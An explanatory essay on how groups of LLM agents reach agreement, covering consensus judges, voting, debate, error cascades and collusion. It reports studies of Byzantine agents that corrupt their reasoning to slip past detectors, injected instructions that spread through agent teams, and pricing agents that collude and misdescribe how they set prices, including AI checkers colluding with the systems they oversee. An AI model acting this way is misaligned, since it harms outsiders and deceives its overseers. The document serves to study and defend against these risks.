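Checking whether two plans are the same is harder than checking whether two numbers are equal. "Leave the flour at the back door at nine on Monday" and "Monday, 9 a.m., rear entrance" describe the same delivery, but "by nine on Monday" might describe a different one.

One option is to ask a language model whether the agents' answers match. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses one as a "consensus judge", instructed to accept abbreviations and paraphrases but to reject different dates or numbers and answers that only partly overlap. If the whole group relies on one judge, however, a fault in that judge affects every agent. If each agent has its own judge, the judges may disagree, and the group then has to reach consensus on whether the answers match.

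Judging answers by similarity can also go wrong when each answer in a chain is close to the next but the first and last differ substantially. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found this fault in their own system. Ten agents, up to two of them Byzantine, judged whether some evidence supported a claim about the climate and explained why. A neural network turned each answer into a point, and answers with similar meanings were meant to lie close together. The software was supposed to treat a group of answers as equivalent only if all of them lay near a central one, but it also accepted chains in which each answer was only near the next. Of the 73 groups it accepted, 5 failed the intended test.

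#### Winning on a tie-break

The researchers also found that two traitors could overturn the honest agents' verdict. In one case, five honest agents thought the evidence was insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. The two traitors sided with the three, which tied the vote 5–5. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the system certified the verdict of the honest minority.

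Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixes this case but not every case. If the honest agents split 4–3–1 between "insufficient", "support" and "refute", two traitors can still give "support" a 5–4 lead. A lead of three is safe, because two traitors can't create it on their own, but it reduces wrong decisions only by leaving more cases undecided. Raising the required lead from one to three cut the share of cases with a decision from 88% to 72%, and from 92% to 64% when the traitors could read the honest answers before writing their own.

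#### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

A subtler traitor gives the same verdict as the honest agents but corrupts the reasoning, for instance by claiming that a finding covers a longer period than it does. Xu and colleagues tested 200 such attacks. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of honest answers, the neural network caught at most 8% of the attacks of any one type.

A much simpler method, which compared the words in each answer with the words that more than half of the other answers used, caught between 38% and 80%. It also gives exactly the same result on every computer. The neural network's output varied slightly between software environments, which is enough to make two honest agents sign different records of the same decision. However, the attackers hadn't tailored their answers to the word test, and one that copied the honest agents' vocabulary more carefully might pass.

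The underlying difficulty was that honest agents explained themselves so differently that their answers often lay further from one another than the attacks lay from a typical honest answer. A limit loose enough to accept 90% of the honest answers would also have accepted most of the attacks. In a small pilot, a stricter answer format reduced the variation among honest answers by a factor of twenty without making the attacks look any more honest. Agents that have to agree on a delivery should therefore probably fill in a form with the day, hour, door and number of sacks, and keep free text out of the formal agreement.

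#### Agreeing on scores instead

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that avoids comparing the meanings of answers. "Worker" agents each write an answer, and "evaluator" agents score every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores for each answer and picks the highest-scoring one, so the evaluators only have to agree on numbers.

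It combines the evaluators' scores by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 83, 84 and 88 and two traitors give it 0, the average falls to 51, but the median is 83.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 exam questions. Two simulated voting systems scored 64 and 50, but Jo and Park had assumed that these systems would accept an answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list. In a test on one question with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs chose an honest worker's answer when six dishonest evaluators were added, but not when seven were.

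It can tolerate more than a third because a separate broadcast procedure first makes sure that all the evaluators have the same scores. The honest majority also has to be good at scoring. In the researchers' example, the best-scoring answer was correct, but a wrong answer came fourth, ahead of two correct ones.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also turns judgments about answers into numbers. Each agent rates its confidence in the answers it receives, because a traitor asked to rate its own answer could claim to be certain.

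### When to use a standard program

If software can compare the options, agents should normally leave the final step to a standard consensus program. They can still discuss which delivery time would be best, but the program then exchanges their proposals and returns one decision. Its designers can prove when it will work, and a mention of traitors doesn't change how it behaves. It is also probably much faster, since each agent must call a language model in every round of conversation. In the tests by Jo and Park, the consensus stage alone took about 221 seconds.

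A fixed rule can produce agreement on a poor choice, though. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents dividing up a set of goals sometimes picked the same one. The paper compared settling these conflicts by a rule based on the agents' index numbers with letting each agent work out, without negotiating, who should have the goal. For all seven models tested, teams finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average when the agents worked it out, and failed trials fell from 37 to 9. But how often the agents reached the same conclusion depended heavily on the model. Perhaps the agents could have made better choices and still reliably agreed if they had worked out their own proposals and let a program settle any disagreement.

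A consensus program also needs a fixed list of members and a realistic limit on how many will be faulty at once. That limit may be hard to justify for AI agents. If ten agents run on the same model and read the same document, one malicious instruction hidden in the document could make all ten faulty, and a program designed to tolerate three faulty members would fail. Using different models and sources of information makes this less likely. Even when the program works, it guarantees only that the members agree, not that their answer is right or fair.

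The bakery, the hotel and the mill don't need to trust a central computer, because each firm can run its own copy of the program. With only three members, they need signatures or a fourth firm. The two buyers would then record the same delivery time even if the mill's agent sent them different ones. But if the bakery wants nine and the hotel wants ten, the program can't determine which should give way.

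## Voting and debate: when a group agrees on the wrong answer

When a consensus program can't settle a question, the bakery, the hotel and the mill could let their agents vote. The vote combines *judgments* if the question has a right answer, such as whether a sack of flour is damp, and *preferences* if the firms want different things, such as different days for the lorry to come. Combining judgments and combining preferences have different theories and fail in different ways.

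### Why many judges can beat one

Suppose five agents inspect the flour and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and exactly three 30.9%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, and with 25 agents this would rise to 98%.

According to the *Condorcet jury theorem* of 1785, if voters choose between two answers, judge independently and are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. If they are each right less than half the time, voting makes the group less accurate than its members. For example, if five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

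Five copies that always make the same mistakes are right 70% of the time, and so are 500 copies.

### How alike the mistakes are

Language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

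Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

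If *k* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula treats them as equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent voters. Kohli measured *r* = 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. An unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or 2.6. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. The corresponding figure for people was 5.8, although the test favours people because their own majority defined the right answers.

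The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose each of three models fails on half the questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter, as independent models would. The questions could fall into four equal groups. If no model fails in one group and a different pair fails in each of the others, the vote is right 25% of the time. If all three models fail in one group and a different model fails alone in each of the others, the vote is right 75% of the time.

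Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails at once. Sixty-seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models had implied that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of the problems.

Votes often fall well short of that ceiling. For 98.4% of the questions on a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored 84.3%.

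Mixing models from different families helps less than one might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used detectors that read models' internal activity and found an error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second, compared with 4% if their errors are independent. The measured rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them, and with another type of detector it was slightly higher between families. Better checkers would help more. In the example, cutting each checker's error rate from 20% to 15% reduces shared errors to 6.8%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

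### What debate adds to a vote

In a *multi-agent debate*, each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. After a few rounds, the majority answer wins. Voting alone can improve accuracy, so a fair test of debate compares the final vote with a vote on the agents' first answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a single agent, a simple vote and debate on seven benchmarks, using groups of five identical agents. A small Qwen model averaged 72% alone, 77% with a simple vote and at most 74% after debate. For a small Llama model the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%.

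Their explanation treats an agent's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose each agent has seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, and answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds a ball for every answer it heard. On average, 70% of the new balls are for the right answer, so the expected share stays at 70% however long the agents talk. The argument assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this argument with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting under other assumptions.

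Wrong answers are sometimes more persuasive than right ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. On a general-knowledge exam, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% after debate. Another mixed group's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Telling the agents that only correct answers would earn a reward did not significantly reduce the switches from right to wrong.

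Debate also reduces the independence that makes a vote useful. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested three small models and found that debate beat a vote on the first answers by at most about one percentage point. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after the agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone.

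Stronger models may gain more from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. A capable model can still do better alone than in a debate. On one task in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 83.4% alone and at most 80.6% in a group of three.

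Developers could make agents more stubborn so that they resist a wrong majority, but stubborn agents also reject good corrections. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 models that a group of other models unanimously supported a wrong answer. The models then abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice exam, and 71.0% on questions that asked for a specific fact. When one member of the group gave the correct answer, the second figure fell to 54.9%. On the exam, the strongest published remedy helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers, but when the group was right, models accepted its correction 15.3 points less often.

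Asking the models to reason step by step improved both figures, but only in subjects where they could work out the answer themselves. So when agents disagree about damp flour, a new moisture meter reading will probably help more than another round of discussion.

### Voting on what to do

More evidence won't settle which delivery day is best for everyone if the firms have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
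|---|---|---|---|
| **Bakery** | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
| **Hotel** | Wednesday | Friday | Monday |
| **Mill** | Friday | Monday | Wednesday |

Monday beats Wednesday by two votes to one, Wednesday beats Friday, and Friday beats Monday. Whichever day the firms choose, two of them would prefer the same other day. If they vote on two days and then put the winner against the third, the third day always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

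Suppose a voting rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that the group must prefer one option to another whenever every voter does, and that its ranking of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular voter's preferences.

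Voters may also lie about their rankings. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that this problem is just as general. Their result covers any rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, and under which at least three options can win. Under every such rule except a dictatorship, some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting its ranking. For example, if the firms vote on Monday against Wednesday and then put the winner against Friday, honest voting leads to Friday, the bakery's last choice. If the bakery's agent pretends to prefer Wednesday to Monday, Wednesday wins both votes. An agent that serves its owner well has a reason to look for such opportunities.

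Letting the agents vote therefore leaves open the most important choice, which is the voting rule. Suppose nine firms share the lorry. Four rank the days Monday, Wednesday, Friday; three rank them Friday, Wednesday, Monday; and two rank them Wednesday, Friday, Monday. Monday wins if the firms pick the day with the most first choices. If they drop the day with the fewest first choices and vote again, Friday beats Monday 5–4. But in head-to-head votes, Wednesday beats Monday 5–4 and Friday 6–3.

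There is a good argument for Wednesday in this example. Each firm likes a day less the further it is from the firm's favourite. When preferences follow this pattern and the number of voters is odd, the median favourite beats every other option, and no firm can gain by lying about its favourite. The mill's ranking in the three-firm example breaks the pattern by putting the middle day last. The median rule still ignores how much each firm cares, which bargaining with payments can take into account.

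### Voters that can copy themselves

If each agent has one vote, the hotel can win by starting more agents. Computer scientists call multiple identities controlled by one owner *Sybils*. Giving large holders fewer votes per token doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an online organisation gives each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens, so that 100 tokens bring 10 votes. A member with 100 tokens can open 100 accounts with one token each and cast 100 votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves that under any rule that ever gives an account votes for its tokens, a large holder who can freely split tokens between accounts has voting power at least proportional to its wealth. For AI agents, a computing budget could play the same role as tokens.

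Requiring a supermajority limits the damage fake votes can do. Suppose up to 20 of 100 votes may be fake, and a change to the timetable needs more than 60 votes. Even if all the fake voters support it, the change needs more than 40 of the 80 genuine votes. In general, the threshold must exceed one half by half the share of fakes, according to a theorem cited in *Safe Voting* (2020). *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) puts the limit for this approach at one third fake voters. Beyond that, the genuine voters couldn't pass a change even if they all wanted it. A supermajority rule also favours any firm that likes the present timetable.

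Voting systems can give new agents very little weight until they earn trust, but *Deliberative Curation* (2026) warns that enough of them can still outvote established members. For example, a thousand newcomers with a hundredth of a vote each have ten votes together.

Another approach gives less weight to messages that resemble each other. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, designed such a method for news feeds. In its simplest version, software groups near-identical messages, gives each group the same total weight and divides that weight among its members. It repeats this for many definitions of "near-identical" and averages the results. If an attacker adds 90 copies to a feed of ten messages, the copies make up 90% of the feed. The method caps the attacker's influence at a level that doesn't depend on the number of copies.

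But similarity doesn't reliably show whether agents have the same owner. Agents from two hotels that independently want Friday would look like copies, while one hotel could have its agents argue for Friday in a hundred different ways.

Options can be cloned too. In the nine-firm vote, an agent could manipulate the result by replacing "Monday" with "Monday at nine" and "Monday at five past nine". If Monday's four supporters split evenly between the two, Friday wins with three first choices. Some voting rules are immune to this, but they don't stop an owner from adding voters.

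Tying votes to principals is a more direct remedy for copied voters. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) formally separates principals from the identities they control. If each firm has one vote to divide equally among its agents, a firm's hundred agents get a hundredth of a vote each. This requires verified links between agents and owners, and a firm could still gain votes by setting up shell companies. The firms must also decide whether a large hotel deserves more votes than a small bakery.

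These weights suit votes on preferences, but not judgments of fact. If one model runs the agents of a hundred hotels, those agents represent a hundred owners in a vote on delivery days. But if the question is whether the flour is damp, their agreement may be little better evidence than one agent's answer, because they all rely on the same model.

### Conventions that nobody voted for

Agents can also settle on a shared habit without voting. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran populations of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their last five interactions but were not told that they belonged to a larger group. With each of four models,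 the whole population converged on one name, usually within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also converged.

Some names won more often than others, even when agents showed no preference at the start. With only the letters Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with chance. By their third interaction, they chose it 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45.1%. Each agent was therefore biased only in how it reacted to its history. Testers could find such a bias by giving a single agent invented histories, but would miss it if they tested only the agent's first choice.

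The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2%, in a Llama 3 population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. The share was larger when the population had already settled on the letter its model favoured. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without these agents. Comparable experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%.

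All four models are now old, and each population contained only one model, so these percentages may not apply to current mixtures of agents. The effect could still be harmful if the convention were a minimum price instead of a letter, because one firm might be able to shift a whole market's habits with a few persistent agents.

### What to record besides the decision

A protocol that stores only a group's verdict omits most of what a reader needs to judge that verdict. Xu and Ounis point out that, under such a protocol, two groups that reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons leave identical records.

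The record should include the answer each agent gave before reading the others', because later agreement may be superficial. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" and had scripted agents insist on a wrong answer. In three of four models, agents that gave in still had clear internal traces of the country the question referred to (Spain, in this example), although nobody had mentioned it. When the researchers hid the agents' own earlier answers, the traces appeared in all four. A trace of "Spain" doesn't prove that the agent still believed the answer was Madrid. Saving the first answers is also much easier than inspecting a model's internals, which few users can do.

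Confidence in a group's answer should be based on past results rather than the vote count. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. A protocol could record each agent's stated confidence and how often earlier decisions with the same level of agreement were correct.

The independence of agents' reports is the hardest thing to reconstruct afterwards. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had agents write up to 32 reports on the same evidence and combined them as if they were independent. The system's estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become far too narrow. Comparing the reports' wording didn't reveal how many sources lay behind them. The protocol should therefore log each agent's model,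 owner and documents at the time of use.

In the flour example, a useful record might show that three agents first answered "damp" and two answered "dry", that all five answered "damp" after talking, and that all five had looked at the same photograph. The baker could then send someone to check the sack.

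## Collective failures, and how collusion differs from wanted cooperation

If five agents judge a sack of flour from the same misleading photograph, each may reason well from what it can see, but the bakery still gets damp flour. A *collective failure* is a harmful outcome that arises from how agents interact and that testing each agent alone may not reveal. The bias that emerged when populations of agents settled on a name was a mild example.

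Hammond and colleagues produced another collective failure with 100 news articles. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles and answer ten factual questions about the story after each rewrite. It got about 96% right at the start and under 60% after the eighth rewrite. Accuracy fell by an average of about 6% per rewrite, a loss that an editor who checked only one rewrite might well accept.

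### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. This gives three failure modes:

- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together, like the driving agents that had learned different countries' rules and blocked an emergency vehicle.
- **Conflict.** Agents with partly different goals miss a Pareto improvement. Hammond and colleagues cite a war game by Rivera and colleagues in which language models ran eight countries. All five models escalated, although peaceful options were available.
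- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and a study by Assad and colleagues found that this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

They also list seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three:

| Risk factor | How it does harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may gain by hiding them | A mill and a bakery both bluff and miss a worthwhile sale |
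| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group | Articles lose facts as models rewrite them |
| Selection pressures | Training or owners' choices favour harmful traits | Owners keep the agents that contribute least to a shared pot |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create feedback loops | Two pricing programs push a textbook to $24 million |
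| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make reckless ones | Two firms lock themselves into different delivery days |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that its members lack | Someone combines several safe models to get round their safeguards |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents give attackers new routes | One doctored image spreads malicious instructions through up to a million agents |

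The textbook was a real case on Amazon in 2011, where two simple programs each set their price based on the other's. If, for example, one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 27% more, each round multiplies the prices by about 1.26. A $100 book then passes $24 million after 55 rounds. Nobody profits from a book that won't sell, so a high price alone doesn't prove collusion.

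### How one error becomes everyone's

Errors can spread through a group even when every agent is trying to help. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three reasons: agents treat one another's output as a starting point for their own reasoning, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and agents store unchecked claims and reuse them.

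Suppose an agent wrongly reports that the mill closes on Fridays. It tells five other agents, and each adopts the error with probability 0.25, so one case creates 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 new cases on average. If every agent that adopts the error tells five more that haven't heard it, the tenth step brings an average of 9.3 new cases, and the numbers keep growing until no new agents are left to tell. With an adoption probability of 0.15, each case creates only 0.75 new ones on average, and the error dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 cases, including the first. The error can keep spreading through a large group only if each case creates more than one new case on average, as with an infectious disease.

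Near the threshold, small precautions can make a big difference. Telling three agents instead of five would also bring 1.25 down to 0.75. But the danger is easy to miss in tests, because even at 1.25 about 55% of errors die out by chance. Three trial runs would all look harmless 17% of the time.

Real agents may repeat an error for many rounds, or they may notice it and drop it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model both possibilities in *From Spark to Fire*. In their model, an error starts to grow if *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the per-round probability that hearing the error from one agent makes another adopt it, and *δ* is the per-round probability that an agent drops it. The network's *spectral radius*, *ρ*, measures how strongly its connections can amplify an error, and equals 5 if every agent hears from five others. In that case, if *β* = 0.15, then *βρ* = 0.75, so the error dies out if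 agents always drop it after one round (*δ* = 1) but spreads if they keep it for two rounds on average (*δ* = 0.5).

Fitting this model to teams of language-model agents gave values of *δ* between 0 and 0.025, which means an agent hardly ever dropped the error once it had adopted it.

They also tested six popular software frameworks for agent teams by planting an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer. This was a severe test, because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, in most cases it reached the final result in no more than 12% of runs. When they added official-sounding phrases such as "per company policy", it did so in 85 to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks.

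How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In the LangGraph framework, an error that began with the supervising agent reached the whole team, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of it.

### When a group behaves like an agent

A cascade can happen in a group that has no aim of its own, but some groups may also show *emergent agency*, meaning that they have abilities or goals their members lack. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) concentrate on abilities in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They describe a team in which one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth hands out the work and writes the report. No member could produce the report alone. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear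 as a "patchwork" of such agents.

One of their arguments was that single models were still limited, and most could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. That argument has weakened, because models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day. Their argument about cost still holds. A firm won't pay for the most capable model if a cheap specialist is good enough, so many different agents will keep dividing up work.

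It is hard to say when such a group has become an agent in its own right. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, over a wide enough range of tasks to count as general intelligence. The range matters because otherwise a mill and a bakery would qualify, since together they turn wheat into bread. But abilities may accumulate gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a group qualifies. The group's boundaries may be unclear too, since agents can copy or delete themselves and hire people for jobs they can't do.

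Beliefs and goals are harder still. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the idea that a group's beliefs and motives can differ from its members'. Suppose three agents should buy flour only if it is both dry and cheap. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is dry but expensive, and the third thinks it is cheap but damp. If they vote on each question separately, "dry" and "cheap" both win 2–1, so the group buys the flour, although two of the three agents would have refused.

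A group might have a goal if it keeps heading for the same result when somebody replaces a member or blocks its usual route, but markets do this too. If one mill closes, bakeries will find flour elsewhere, and few people would say that the market has the goal of supplying them.

Safety measures are possible without a definition. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the marketplace where agents meet, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and outside regulation. The marketplace could require deposits that agents lose if they misbehave, pause trading when activity suddenly surges, and charge agents for filling a shared database with repetitive text. It would also restrict the agents' access to the outside world. But the researchers acknowledge that agents are useful only if they can affect that world, and any channel that lets them do so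 could also let them cause harm.

The researchers say that many of these measures still need development. If the layers all rely on one model, they could also all miss the same danger, for the same reason that extra copies of a model add little to a vote.

### What makes cooperation collusive

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly describes it as cooperation "in an undesired manner". But one party may want cooperation that another does not. When the bakery's and the hotel's agents stop outbidding each other for flour, this pleases their owners but not the mill.

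More detailed definitions usually combine three tests. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), for example, requires agents to coordinate secretly, depart from the rules that the system's designer intended, and benefit at the expense of others. The tests give different answers in difficult cases:

| | Secret agreement? | Harm to outsiders? | Against the system's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mills' pricing programs keep prices high without communicating | No | Yes | Yes, if the purpose is competition |
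| Lorry drivers' agents openly refuse shifts below an agreed wage | No | Yes, the mill pays more | Depends on who sets the purpose |
| Two agents on a team share useful notes in private | Yes | No | No |

Secrecy is a poor test for collusion. It would miss the mills, whose customers overpay, and wrongly flag the two agents with the useful notes. Secrecy can still be evidence, since agents that hide their messages may have a reason to. Intent is also a poor test, because, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out, AI systems may collude without any explicit malicious intent. Two mills could charge the same high price just because both asked the same model what to charge.

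Harm to outsiders is too broad a test for collusion on its own. If two bakeries share a van and use the savings to cut their prices, a third bakery may lose customers, but most people want this kind of cooperation. The drivers' refusal also harms an outsider, because it raises the mill's costs. Yet many countries let workers bargain together over pay, while forbidding rival firms to fix prices together.

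The system's purpose is the most useful of the three tests if somebody has the authority to set it. The hotel's manager can set it for the hotel's own agents. When agents belong to different firms, the purpose has to come from the law or the rules of the marketplace. Collusion is cooperation among some agents against that purpose, or against the interests of outsiders whom those rules protect. This definition counts the mills' conduct as collusion but not the shared notes. It leaves the drivers' case to the law, which should probably decide it.

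Collusion is also a risk outside markets. Several methods for making AI safe use one AI system to check or attack another, and these methods fail if the two systems cooperate. Hammond and colleagues warn that such systems may collude because they share the same misaligned goal, and so have no competition between them to overcome.

### Pricing programs that never talk

Two sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages, using the same kind of strategy that let the bakery and the hotel share delivery slots. Suppose two mills can each produce a sack for 10, and their customers will buy 100 sacks a week at any price up to 14. Prices are whole numbers. The cheaper mill gets all the orders, and if the prices are equal, each gets half.

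If both mills charge 11, each earns 50 a week. Neither gains by changing its price alone, because at 12 it would sell nothing and at 10 it would make no profit. If both charge 14, each earns 200, but a mill that cuts its price to 13 takes all the orders and earns 300. Now suppose each mill's program charges 14 until the other charges less, and then charges 11 for good. If trading continues each week with probability *c*, keeping to 14 is worthwhile when

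200/(1 − *c*) ≥ 300 + 50*c*/(1 − *c*),

which means that *c* must be at least 0.4. With three mills sharing the orders it must be at least 0.625, because each mill gives up less by starting a price war and gains more customers by undercutting.

In the delivery game, the threat of retaliation made both firms better off at nobody else's expense. Here the mills gain 300 a week between them, and their customers pay all of it. If some customers would pay no more than 12, the high price also prevents sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller.

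This calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that programs will learn to set them. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs could learn this by trial and error in a simulated market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models need no such training and can follow instructions in plain English, which makes them more plausible as real pricing agents. Fish and colleagues, cited in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), found in experiments that language models can also reach high prices without being told to collude.

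More recent experiments confirm that this can happen, and suggest that reading an agent's reasoning isn't a reliable way to catch it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. It checked whether each model's written reasoning matched what actually drove its prices and, separately, whether the model reported its intentions accurately. The most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing still priced above the competitive level in both kinds of market.

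It is less clear how often this will happen in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Real sellers differ, and one difference can end the arrangement. If one of the two mills expects to close soon, its *c* may be below 0.4, in which case it will undercut the other no matter how patient the other is.

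The German petrol study is stronger evidence in this respect because it used real prices. The 28% rise was in markets with two competitors, while the average across all markets with competition was 9%. Collusion would explain this pattern, since it is easier to sustain with fewer sellers. But those algorithms predate language-model agents, so we can't infer from these figures how much today's agents would raise prices.

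### Measuring collusion inside a team

In a market, people can argue about what the agents should have done. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying teams with a stated objective. In one simulation, each agent plays a software engineer and picks a task from a shared list. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tasks it covers, and falls if agents choose tasks that don't suit their skills or two agents pick the same one.

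The researchers call a group of two or more agents *Δ-collusive* if the group's choices leave the team's score at least *Δ* below the best possible score. In practice, they use the team's score under normal conditions in place of the best possible score. If a team normally scores 100 and two agents' choices reduce this to 90, the pair is *Δ*-collusive for any *Δ* up to 10.

This definition makes collusion measurable, but it doesn't require an agreement, so two agents that are merely clumsy could meet it. It can also miss agents that help themselves without harming the overall result. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some agents to covertly favour their own group. When the group included the agent that controlled supplies, its members did well, while the hospital's overall losses stayed at the normal level.

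*Coalition advantage* is meant to detect such cases. An agent's *regret* is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently, with everyone else's choices held fixed. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose the two agents in a group could each have earned 1 more, while the four agents outside it could have earned 2, 3, 3 and 4 more. The average regret is 1 inside the group and 3 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 2.

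#### A private channel and no instructions

The best-known result in *COLOSSEUM* comes from giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel without telling them to collude or hinting that they should. Compared with runs in which all messages were public, coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models tested. A language model also rated the conversations for signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and this rating rose by at least 1 point for only 2 models.

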